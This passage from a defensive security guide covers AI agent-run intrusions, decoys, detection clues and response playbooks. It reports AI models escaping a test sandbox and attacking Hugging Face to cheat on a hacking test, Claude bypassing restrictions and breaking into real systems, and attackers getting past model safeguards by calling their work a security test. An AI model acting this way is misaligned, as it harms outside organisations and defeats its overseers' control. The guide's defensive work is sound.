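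Decoys may work better against an agent that searches widely than against one that already has a working route. SANS describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which an agent issued about 20,000 commands, and the defending team said afterwards that it should have had decoys. SANS argues, plausibly, that an agent searching so widely would trip a decoy within an hour, while a careful person would leave it alone. Ghifiardi's agent, however, had a working route and didn't need to explore. The insurer should therefore put fake credentials where an intruder has to look, such as where a script used to store a real password, and remove the real one.

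Legitimate AI agents can also trigger decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it and lost its access. The insurer's first response to a triggered decoy should therefore be something it can easily reverse, such as suspending access for 15 minutes.

The security company Tracebit, which sells decoys, has tested a more disruptive one. Tracebit hides a short text, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, in a fake secret so that the attacker's model refuses to continue. Tracebit's *Context bombs* reports that across 152 runs with five leading models, the share ending in a complete takeover of a cloud account fell from 36% to 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. Lagonsin (2026) explains in *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks* that the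 tests used a practice environment on Amazon's cloud.

Schneier on Security objects that this works only against models with safety restrictions, and expects more attackers to run models without them. The planted text could also disrupt the insurer's own investigations, because the security assistant may refuse to continue if it reads the text while investigating an alert. The team should therefore keep the text out of the assistant's input. The fake secret would raise an alarm even if the attacker's model ignored the text.

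### Agents that recognise decoys, and legal limits

Attackers can adapt by telling their agents what a decoy looks like. Cordeiro and colleagues compared two versions of one attacking agent that differed only in their prompts. The ordinary version identified 19% of decoy services. The other version, whose prompt explained known warning signs, identified 97% and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both versions received nearly the same evidence, but the ordinary version didn't interpret it as a sign of deception.

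Fake credentials could be much less effective against an intruder who can recognise them. Suppose the insurer leaves nine fake credentials and one real one where an intruder will find them. If the intruder tries them in random order, there is a 90% chance that the first is fake and raises an alarm. If the intruder has a 97% chance of recognising and discarding each fake, the chance of an alarm before they try the real credential falls to about 12%. Replacing the real credential with a tenth fake would do more than planting another nine fakes alongside it.

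This example probably overstates the problem for fake credentials. The 97% result was for well-known honeypot programs, which imitate services in recognisably flawed ways. A fake password in a file runs no software that could have such flaws. But it still needs a believable name, age and location, and the team should avoid a decoy product's default text.

Attackers can also target decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues found that a single malformed message could freeze Conpot, a program that imitates industrial equipment. Its network ports still appeared open, and its log recorded nothing. The insurer should keep decoys isolated from real systems, update them, and regularly access them to check that the alarm still works.

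The law limits how far a defender can go. A fake password or an endless folder affects only an intruder who uses the defender's system. The version of Mantis that takes control of the attacker's computer is a form of hacking back, and Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that this raises legal and ethical concerns. In the United States, the main computer crime law has no general exception for victims who break into an attacker's machine. Attackers often work from hijacked computers, so the machine a defender breaks into may belong to another victim. *Say Shibboleth* rejects such countermeasures as a general defence for this reason. The insurer should keep its decoys passive and ask a lawyer before planting instructions that make an agent act on any system outside the company.

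### Removing unnecessary targets

In Ghifiardi's experiment, closing the leaking page stopped every theft without any deception, which supports older advice. CISA also prioritises ordinary precautions in its December guidance on agentic offensive frameworks, telling organisations to limit what they expose to the internet, patch promptly, strengthen logins, restrict permissions and divide their networks.

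CISA recommends *phishing-resistant* second factors for logins, such as a hardware security key, which responds only to the genuine site's address. A code sent by text message doesn't qualify, because an employee can type it into a fake page and the attacker can use it immediately. CISA also advises removing older login methods, which may let an attacker get around the second factor. The insurer's login-risk scorer creates a similar gap by skipping the second factor when a login looks safe. The team should require it every time, at least for administrators and analysts, so that an attacker who fools the scorer still needs the second factor.

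Dividing a network, or segmentation, removes edges from the attack graph. Suppose all 900 of the insurer's laptops can connect to one another. An intruder on one laptop then has 899 others to try, and an agent can try them all quickly. Laptops rarely need to connect directly, so blocking those connections rarely disrupts work, and it leaves the intruder with only a few servers to try, which the team can watch closely. CISA applies the same principle to internet-facing equipment, which should be able to reach only the internal systems it needs. An attacker who takes over the insurer's remote-access server should still be unable to connect directly to the customer database.

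*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes the case for "defensive minimalism" made by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Defensive minimalism means reducing what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities that people need for their jobs. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced uniform automated scans. AI agents now let attackers examine even a small company closely with little effort, including its custom software, old interfaces, forgotten web addresses, past versions of its code and archived copies of its website.

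A company therefore can't rely on being obscure. Roth also argues that faster detection won't solve the problem, because an alert may arrive in seconds while managers take an hour to decide whether to shut down an important system. If nobody needed that system, removing it beforehand would have avoided the decision.

The argument is strongest for things that nobody uses, such as a test website left over from an old project, because removing them costs almost nothing. It weakens as removal disrupts more normal work. Suppose the insurer has an old document-upload service that 12 brokers still use, and closing it would add two hours of work a month for each of them. At $50 an hour, that is $14,400 a year. If the service has a 1% annual chance of causing a $2 million loss, closing it saves an average of $20,000 a year, so it is worth closing.

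By contrast, removing remote access would cost the insurer more than it saves if 300 claims handlers each lost ten minutes a day without it. Over 220 working days they would lose 11,000 hours, worth $550,000. The team earlier estimated a 10% annual chance of a $2 million loss through the remote-access server, or $200,000 a year on average. Requiring a company laptop and a security key for each connection would preserve most of the benefit to staff and keep out an attacker who has only a stolen password.

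Minimalism also does little to reduce the risk from access that people need. The fake recruiter in the Binance theft reached an engineer through that engineer's own work computer, and an engineer can't do the job without some access to code and internal tools. The insurer can instead limit how long such access lasts, for instance by granting a powerful permission for two hours when somebody asks for it. The employee loses a few minutes, and an intruder who gets in on another day won't have that permission.

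Closing too many services can create new targets by driving staff to unapproved tools. A claims handler who can no longer share photographs with a repair shop might use a personal file-sharing account, which the insurer can't monitor or secure. Before closing a service, the team should check its logs for the past year and ask the departments that used it, since some tasks come up only at annual renewals. It can switch the service off for a month before deleting it, so anyone who still needs it has time to say so.

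## Judging whether an attack is AI-based

Some intruders will get in even after the insurer has removed everything it doesn't need. The logs will rarely show directly what software they used, so the team has to judge whether AI agents are carrying out the intrusion and whether somebody is attacking one of the insurer's own models.

### How an agentic offensive framework works

An agentic offensive framework connects a human operator to one or more language models and a set of hacking tools. Against the insurer, a run might go as follows:

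1. *Goal.* The operator types an instruction in ordinary language, such as "get this insurer's customer records".
2. *Plan.* A planning agent divides the goal into tasks, such as listing the insurer's internet-facing systems and searching for leaked passwords.
3. *Tool use.* A worker agent requests a network scan, and the framework runs it.
4. *Reading results.* The scan returns text that mentions an old document-upload service. The worker adds this to a record that all the agents share.
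5. *Next step.* The planner reads the new entry and assigns a worker to try known flaws in the service. If they all fail, it moves on to the leaked passwords.

ARTEX follows this pattern. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a main agent with planners and workers under it, all sharing one graph of facts, findings and goals. ARTEX has no language model of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and several others among the models ARTEX can use. Attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and have no visible safeguards when the operator presents the work as a security test.

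A conventional attack script also runs tools and reacts to results, but only in ways its author anticipated. If a login page displays a message that an account is locked until 14:00, a script with no rule for that message keeps guessing passwords. A language model can read the message and try a different account. This ability to adapt distinguishes agents from scripts better than speed does, since scripts are fast too.

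### The record from 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did much of the attackers' work. SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine* dates the campaign to September 2025 and attributes it to a group linked to the Chinese state. The group used AI to target about thirty large organisations with little human involvement, and breached only a few.

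ARTEX later gave similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. By August, according to the FBI, criminals and spies were misusing it, and attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people in one campaign against South Korean financial institutions. The developer, who said the tool was for authorised testing, withdrew it on 8 October.

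Copies of ARTEX kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of the panels, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

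On 21 October, Microsoft attributed a much larger operation to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links the group to a compromise of the software supplier ConnectWise. The group took over the logins that ConnectWise's cloud backup software used to reach customers' systems. Its agents then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) adds that the group had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since as early as September.

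In several of these attacks, Storm-0940 gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI and Canadian officials give the same figure, but the FBI cites Microsoft for it and the Canadian cases may overlap with Microsoft's, so these may not be three separate observations.

The figure of 2,250 tenants has also caused confusion. One version of the FBI's November alert describes "access" to that many, but the version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins", which matches Microsoft's account. Storm-0940 probably entered far fewer tenants.

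Eight days after Microsoft's report, the security company CrowdStrike described another campaign, by a China-based espionage group it calls Vapor Panda, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). From 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, defence bodies and telecoms companies. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the group had broken into nine of them and installed malware. The group also guessed passwords or scanned for credentials at 12 or more others.

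*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of the damage. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, roughly 140, were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in. Nine is therefore the firmer figure for serious intrusions, and the 140 may include many cases where the attackers got little.

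### What the human operators still did

According to The Hacker News, people chose the targets and supervised the agents in every campaign documented so far. Vapor Panda's operator also stepped in during intrusions, telling the agents to write web shells (small programs that give remote control of a web server) and to extract administrators' passwords. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to find and concentrate on Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's security software.

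In one intrusion, the operator supplied authentication keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. The agents used the keys to forge an administrator's token and read mailboxes. In one user's sent mail they found settings for the organisation's remote-access network, which they combined with a key that had apparently leaked earlier to extend their access. Whether an attack is AI-based is usually a matter of degree, as it was here, so it is more useful to ask whether agents are doing most of the work between a person's instructions.

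Analysts know these details because the server that controlled Vapor Panda's agents intermittently exposed its files, including transcripts of the agents' work and the operator's messages. A victim sees only commands and logins, so the insurer can rarely expect such proof about its own intruder, and certainly not in the first hour.

### The signs the FBI published

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, lists signs that agents in general, or ARTEX in particular, may be behind an attack. Some involve APIs, the interfaces through which programs query one another, and user agents, the labels that programs send to identify themselves. The second and third columns below are an assessment of how far a defender can rely on each sign:

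| Sign | How an attacker can hide it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of traffic, including rapid queries to several APIs | Slow the agents down or spread requests over many addresses | Scanners, backup jobs and ordinary attack scripts |
| Failed requests that the sender quickly reworks | Add delays and limit retries | Scripts that contain a list of variations |
| Newly found credentials used at once | Wait a day before using them | Password-testing scripts |
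| Accounts created within seconds | Create accounts one at a time | Scripts, and IT staff adding new employees in bulk |
| "artex" in user agents or file names | Edit the name in the code | Hired testers, or another attacker posing as an ARTEX user |
| Traffic from any of 102 listed internet addresses | Rent new addresses | Innocent customers who later receive the same address from a cloud provider |

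The FBI warns about the last two rows because attackers sometimes change the user agent after their first reconnaissance, copying a domain name or using words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". The insurer should not treat such a label as evidence that a visitor is friendly.

Attackers can easily hide names because ARTEX's code is public. Trent lists further traces that CrowdStrike recommended looking for, including a folder called "artx5v" and cloud roles whose names begin with "artx-". These are worth checking because a search takes almost no effort and careless attackers leave defaults in place, but the team can conclude very little from finding none. Trent also suggests watching for heavy use of language models, since Vapor Panda's planners read about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) during one intrusion. That seems unlikely to help most victims, because the planners ran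 on the attacker's server and their traffic to the model never crossed the victim's network.

An attacker can hide a burst of commands by slowing down, but the intrusion then takes longer. CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. If an intrusion's length depends only on the number of commands, one that takes three hours at 1,500 an hour would take nearly five days at 40. A ransomware gang may not want to wait that long. But a group working on 200 targets at once could slow its agents to 40 commands an hour at each and still issue 8,000 an hour in total, so patient spies may lose little by slowing down.

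CISA also recommends watching for disabled security tools and for outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system. Both are good signs of an intrusion, but they are weak evidence that the attacker is using AI, because human attackers disable security tools too. A decoy containing a planted instruction can give better evidence if the intruder obeys the instruction within a second or two.

### Signs that somebody is probing a detection model

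The FBI's signs mostly concern network intrusions. For an attack on a detection model, the team has to look at the model's scores, particularly how they change between similar items.

Suppose five closely related attachments reach the insurer from new addresses over two days. The email filter scores them 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.82 and 0.78, and its threshold is 0.80. The sender may be altering one file until it passes. But five different scores can arrive in 120 orders, so if the order were random, they would fall every time in 1 case in 120. If the filter receives 600 such groups of related files in a month, about five will show this pattern by chance. The falling scores are a reason to open the fifth file in an isolated environment, and what the file does there is much stronger evidence.

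Probing would look different on other models. Somebody testing the login-risk scorer might try one account repeatedly, changing the device, then the location, then the hour. Fraudsters who have found the limit for automatic payment may submit many claims just below it. With the security assistant, the clearest signs are whole sentences in a username field, or a closed alert whose stated reason repeats text from the logs.

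An attacker who practised on a purchased copy of the product leaves none of these traces, so the team has to rely on later evidence. For example, a program that the endpoint classifier passed might start a command shell, or a second product might flag it.

A sudden fall in alerts is harder to interpret, because attackers may have learned to evade the model or the vendor may have changed it. Rerunning the fixed set of files from the quarterly tests helps to distinguish the two. If the product still catches the same files, it becomes more likely that the attacks changed rather than the model. Even clear evidence of evasion doesn't show that the attacker used AI.

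### Combining the clues

The team can combine clues with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. For an intrusion in which the team observes some clue,

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue | agents) / P(clue | no agents).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It shows how much more often the clue appears in agent-run intrusions than in others.

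As a hypothetical example, suppose the team starts with a 0.2 probability that agents are running an intrusion, then sees a burst of activity that occurs in 80% of agent-run intrusions and 20% of others. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5. The probability is no higher, even though such bursts occur in most agent-run intrusions, because an intrusion without agents was four times as likely to begin with.

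The team then notices that the intruder keeps reworking failed requests within seconds. If this clue is independent of the first and has a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds become 6 to 1 and the probability 6/7, or about 0.86.

The two clues are probably not independent. Bursts and rapid retries both come from automation, so an ordinary script that produces one will often produce the other. Suppose 60% of agent-run intrusions show rapid retries, with or without a burst, compared with 10% of other intrusions overall, which gives the ratio of 6. Among other intrusions that have already shown a burst, most of which are scripts, the share might be 30%. The correct ratio for the second clue is then 2, and the final probability is 0.67 instead of 0.86. The team should therefore look for clues of different kinds, such as a burst together with a distinctive file name.

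The absence of a clue is also evidence. With the original figures, the absence of a burst has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, which lowers the probability that agents ran the intrusion from 0.2 to about 0.06. That estimate would mislead the team if attackers had learned to hide their bursts. If only 40% of agent-run intrusions now produce a burst, its absence lowers the probability only to about 0.16, and its presence raises it only to 0.33.

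Finding a distinctive name is much stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose "artex" appears in 20% of agent-run intrusions and 0.5% of others. If the initial probability that an intrusion was agent-run is 0.2, finding "artex" raises it to about 0.91, while not finding it lowers it only to 0.17.

The starting probability that an attack is AI-based matters as much as the clues, and public evidence gives only a rough idea of it. CrowdStrike told Kapko it had seen about 45 agentic attacks in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Nobody can convert these counts into a share of all attacks without knowing how many other attacks there were. Some of the increase may also come from analysts learning what to look for. But if the increase was real and the number of other attacks stayed constant, a probability of 0.2 in September would have risen to about 0.41 by the end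 of October.

*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) gives another way to estimate the share of breaches caused by AI agents. Incident response firms told Reuters that in the past month they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches than last year. If agents caused the whole increase and nothing else changed, they would account for 23% (0.3 / 1.3) to 50% (1 / 2) of current breaches. The share would be lower if agents caused only part of the increase, and higher if they also replaced some intrusions that people would otherwise have run by hand.

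If the starting probability is 0.5, the burst alone raises it to 0.8, and both clues together raise it to 0.96 if they are independent. Reasonable analysts could thus reach 0.5 or 0.8 from the same burst, depending on their starting probability. The team should record and date its starting probability, and review it monthly while the number of attacks is changing this quickly.

The likelihood ratios are also uncertain. Known agent-run intrusions were often recognised because they were noisy or because the attacker left a control server exposed. Quiet ones are missing from the record, so any estimate of how often agents produce bursts is probably too high.

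### Scripts, testers and stray agents

When the main sign of AI is speed, the most likely alternative explanation is an ordinary script. CrowdStrike compares an agent running 1,500 commands an hour with a person typing 40, but 1,500 an hour is only one command every 2.4 seconds, and a simple script can easily run faster than that. To tell a script from an agent, the team should read a sequence of failed requests. A script usually works through a list whatever the server replies, while an agent is more likely to change the part of the request that the error message identified as the problem, or to abandon the approach and try something unrelated.

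Hired testers can produce every sign on the FBI's list, since ARTEX's stated purpose was authorised testing. Before any test, the insurer should record the testers' internet addresses, the dates and a telephone number, and keep the record where an intruder cannot edit it. If a burst arrives, an analyst can then quickly check whether it is a test by calling that number. A supplier's testers may also stray into the insurer's systems by mistake, so the record should include major suppliers' security contacts.

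An apparent attack may also come from an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, run by a company with no hostile intent. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. It also bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

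Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases. In four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. These were AI-run intrusions and would have looked like it to the affected organisations, although nobody had intended to attack them.

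Such cases seem to be rare compared with deliberate attacks. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The insurer can't calculate a rate from that total, because many of the transcripts came from settings with no internet connection, and other companies' agents may behave differently. These incidents are also hard to notice, even for the company running the agent. The fourth happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it only in August.

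In the insurer's logs, a stray agent might not hide its origin or install malware, and it might stop once it had finished some unrelated task. These signs are not conclusive, because an attacker's agent may also pause or use a respectable cloud provider. The insurer should therefore treat unauthorised access as an attack until the agent's operator explains it, and then confirm that explanation through a contact it found independently.

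There may also be no intrusion at all. The FBI's first ARTEX alert came out on 13 November, during a run of large outages that affected Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had linked none of these outages to ARTEX and that technical faults explained several. News of AI attacks makes people more likely to think of AI as the cause, so if the insurer's login service fails that week, the team should still check for an expired certificate or a faulty update.

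### When the label matters

CISA found that these frameworks don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, which suggests that it may not matter much whether an attack is labelled AI-based. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike likewise told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks are new. If an intruder has stolen an employee's password, the team has to disable that account whether a person or an AI agent is using it, and arguing about the label only delays this.

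Some evidence counts against a strict reading of CISA's finding. Greig reports Amazon's account of Chinese hackers allegedly using Cairn, another framework, to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar development, though turning a flaw into a working attack is different from discovering it. If agents start to find many new flaws, the fact that a server was fully patched will be weaker evidence that the intruder got in some other way. But one alleged case doesn't overturn CISA's general finding, which rests on numerous incidents.

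The better reason to label an attack AI-based is that the label helps defenders predict what the intruder will do next. The FBI points out that ARTEX's noisy traffic may set off alerts but leave defenders little time to act on them. Agents also pursue several paths at once and replan when one fails, so blocking a single address may stop a script but only divert an agent. If an operator has told agents to avoid monitored machines, an absence of alerts from endpoint software is less reassuring.

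Suppose the team must either isolate the claims system now or investigate for an hour first. Isolating it before investigating adds an average of $200,000 in lost business. During that hour, an agent-run intrusion has a 30% chance of reaching the customer database and any other intrusion has a 2% chance. The loss would be $2 million. If *p* is the probability that agents are involved, the expected loss from waiting is

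*p* × 0.30 × $2,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000 + $560,000 × *p*.

Waiting is better while *p* is below about 0.29. At the original 0.2, the expected loss from waiting is $152,000, so the team should investigate. After the burst raises *p* to 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is $320,000, so the team should isolate the system. The second clue raises *p* to 0.86 but doesn't change the decision, so the team gains nothing by waiting for it. These figures are invented, and different ones would change the threshold. If isolating the system cost only $30,000, the team should do it at once, whatever the value of *p*.

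The team should respond to the speed it observes, whether or not the attack is AI-based, since a fast script can also reach the database within an hour. The AI label mainly adds information about the intruder's ability to adapt, which the team can often test directly. If the team blocks one route and the intruder tries a different one within a minute, it should plan for an opponent that keeps changing routes, even if nobody ever proves that a language model was choosing them.

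The label matters more when the insurer's own AI is the target, because text planted for the security assistant can also distort any estimate of *p* based on the assistant's summaries. An analyst should therefore confirm each clue in the original logs before combining any of them.

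## Responding to an attack carried out with AI

Isolating the claims system is useful only if somebody can do it in time. Suppose an alert arrives at 2 a.m. and the on-call analyst takes 10 minutes to log in, 25 to reach somebody who can authorise a shutdown, and 20 to explain the problem and carry out the shutdown, for a total of 55 minutes. Lowenstein, a US law firm, cites a review of more than 750 major incidents in which the fastest attackers went from first access to taking data in 72 minutes. The alert may come well after first access, so 55 minutes could be too slow. The firm advises companies to test how long each approval takes. The insurer can shorten the delay most by settling beforehand who decides what.

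### The response cycle in NIST SP 800-61

The standard American guide to incident response is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, now in its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The previous revision described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. NIST withdrew that revision in April 2025 and replaced the cycle with a model that the audit firm Linford & Co describes as more flexible and driven by outcomes.

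Revision 3 uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST (2025) emphasised in its announcement that all six play a part in incident response. CISO Insights' *Integrating Incident Response* describes a new cycle in which govern, identify and protect make up preparation, while detect, respond and recover make up the response. Lessons from each incident feed back into all six functions.

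For the insurer, "govern" includes deciding who may shut down the claims system. "Identify" covers the inventory and the attack graph, and "protect" covers the countermeasures. The team detects an intrusion by weighing clues, responds by containing it, and recovers by restoring systems it can trust. It should apply lessons as it learns them, rather than wait for a review meeting a month later. If an agent got in through an unprotected access key, the team needs to look for similar keys the same day.

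A cycle built on outcomes doesn't specify what an analyst should do during an attack, so the insurer has to write those steps itself. A well-documented intrusion from July 2026 shows where they can fail.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset caused one of the company's processing machines to run an AI agent's code. The agent took control of the underlying server, collected credentials and spread through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

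When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had powered the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own. According to Cloud Security Alliance (2026), two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. No human directed the attack. Hugging Face had to start containing the intrusion before it knew whether the attacker was a criminal, a spy or an AI agent acting on its own.

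SANS used the case to ask other security teams a question: "Could we investigate twenty thousand commands?" The number is rounded up. A later timeline from Hugging Face, quoted by the link collection skybrian-links, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. At one minute per action, reading them all would take one analyst 293 hours, or the insurer's whole team of six about six working days if they split the work. At one minute per group, the team would need a little over two working days.

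Hugging Face used language-model agents to read the log and finished in hours. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work because the attack commands in the log made the requests look like an attack. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

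A small team can't easily copy this. SANS advises such teams to rent capacity to run a model instead of buying hardware, and to approve the arrangement before an incident. Renting gives up part of the privacy benefit, so the insurer should agree on confidentiality terms and remove credentials from the logs before sending them. It should also test the model beforehand on a sample of real attack commands to check that it doesn't refuse to read them.

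The results of a model's log analysis still need checking. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists hallucinated log entries among the signs of an AI-driven attack. An attacking model can record that it copied a database that never existed, and a model analysing the log may repeat the claim. The insurer should check any entry about a copied database against the database's own records. It may also have less evidence than Hugging Face had, because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs, which most victims never see.

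The most avoidable failure came earlier, in the alerting. Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection connected the warning signs, but according to SANS, the alerts arrived over a weekend with too low a severity, and nobody on call was paged. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### A playbook for a suspected agent-run intrusion

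US agencies published a good deal of advice on such intrusions in the week before 6 December. CISA tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment actions, and to approve and test those actions in advance. The FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift on 30 November. gHale (2026), in *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*, lists its six recommendations:

- Decide in advance who can act in an emergency.
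- Know what each machine credential can reach and how to shut it off.
- Check software updates, and be ready to remove a harmful one.
- Limit what AI tools can do, and require a person's approval for important decisions.
- Confirm people's identity before giving them access.
- Plan how to keep essential services running during an attack.

The insurer's playbook turns this advice into seven steps:

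| Step | Action | Who decides | What differs from a human-paced intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Page the on-call analyst | Fixed rule | Several minor alerts on connected systems count as one serious alert |
| First containment | Suspend the account and isolate the machine | Fixed rule for one account or laptop; head of claims for the claims system | Containment comes before investigation |
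| Evidence capture | Copy memory, disks and logs | On-call analyst | Copying starts as soon as the machine is isolated |
| Search for parallel footholds | Check every account and machine the intruder could have reached | Lead investigator | The team assumes there are several |
| Credential replacement | Replace every credential within the intruder's reach | Head of security | Machine credentials change at the same time as passwords |
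| Recovery | Rebuild systems from clean copies and reopen them | Each system's owner, with the head of security's agreement | Rebuilding may be faster than tracing every change |
| Reporting | Inform the police, regulators and customers | Head of legal | The first report goes out before the team understands the attack |

The trigger has to work when no single event looks urgent. The insurer's rule pages the analyst if anybody uses a decoy credential or turns off a security tool, or if three medium alerts occur within a day on systems connected on the attack graph. SANS suggests testing such rules by asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. A company with no night staff can pay an outside firm to watch its alerts, but that firm also needs permission to act.

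The FBI recommends automating the core of initial containment, so that software revokes compromised credentials and isolates affected systems, and staff review the activity afterwards. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's Cyber Division, says an organisation has to decide which protections can take effect automatically and, separately, who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*).

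At the insurer, software is allowed to suspend one account or isolate one laptop, and the on-call analyst can reverse either action. The head of claims or a deputy must approve taking the claims system offline, but if neither answers within ten minutes, the analyst decides. The analyst then checks that the action worked on every affected machine, because a laptop that was switched off may have missed the command.

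Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos points out in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that the person who receives an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. The insurer can prepare for a similar decision before an attack by listing what stops working when each system goes offline.

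Containment can easily destroy evidence. Switching a computer off erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's programs and keys, so the analyst should cut the network connection and leave the machine running. CISA advises practising how to collect memory captures, disk images, files and the diagnostic bundles that vendors' support teams use. It also recommends keeping logs on a separate, protected system, where an intruder who controls a server can't delete them. If the insurer's cloud service automatically deletes idle servers, somebody has to pause the deletions.

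The investigator next looks for other ways in. The agent at Hugging Face worked from many short-lived environments and kept moving its control channel between public services, so blocking one address would have done little to stop it. The investigator starts with each credential the intruder used, lists every machine it logged into, and then checks those machines for new accounts, keys and scheduled tasks. If the team has an independent 90% chance of finding each foothold, it has a 66% chance of finding all of them if there are four, but only a 35% chance if there are ten. This is a strong reason to rebuild any machine the intruder controlled, even if the team finds nothing on it.

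The team should suspend exposed credentials at once, but issue replacements only to machines it has isolated or rebuilt, because an intruder who still controls a server can steal a new password as soon as somebody stores it there. The team must also cancel active sessions, since a stolen login token may keep working after the password changes.

Suppose the insurer has 400 machine credentials and each takes 15 minutes to replace by hand. The work would take 100 hours, or nearly 17 hours for six people working without a break. A tested script could do most of it in much less time. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only specific tasks. This limits the damage, but a token stolen halfway through its one-hour life still works for 30 minutes, long enough for 750 commands at the speed CrowdStrike observed for ARTEX.

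The Cloud Security Alliance prefers recovering from known-good copies to reconstructing an agent's steps, some of which may never have happened. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised servers and fixed the flaws in its dataset processing. If such flaws are left open, an agent could return by the same route within minutes. The insurer would restore its login service first, because the other systems depend on it, and claims handlers would use paper forms until the claims system's owner agreed to reopen it. Countershift likewise asks organisations to make sure systems are safe before bringing them back.

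The team should rehearse all of this and time it. If the head of claims misses the ten-minute limit in two exercises, the insurer should give the decision to somebody else. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests adding complications such as a second serious incident or a model that refuses to analyse the evidence. SANS adds a case that few plans include, an intrusion caused by a supplier's own test. The insurer needs to know whom to call in that case and what it owes its customers.

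### When to contain automatically

The insurer needs a rule for when software should act without asking. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real intrusion, *C* the cost of a wrongful shutdown, and *L* the loss that acting now avoids, after subtracting the disruption the shutdown itself causes. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the cost of a mistake arises only if there is no intrusion. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is larger, which means when

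*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

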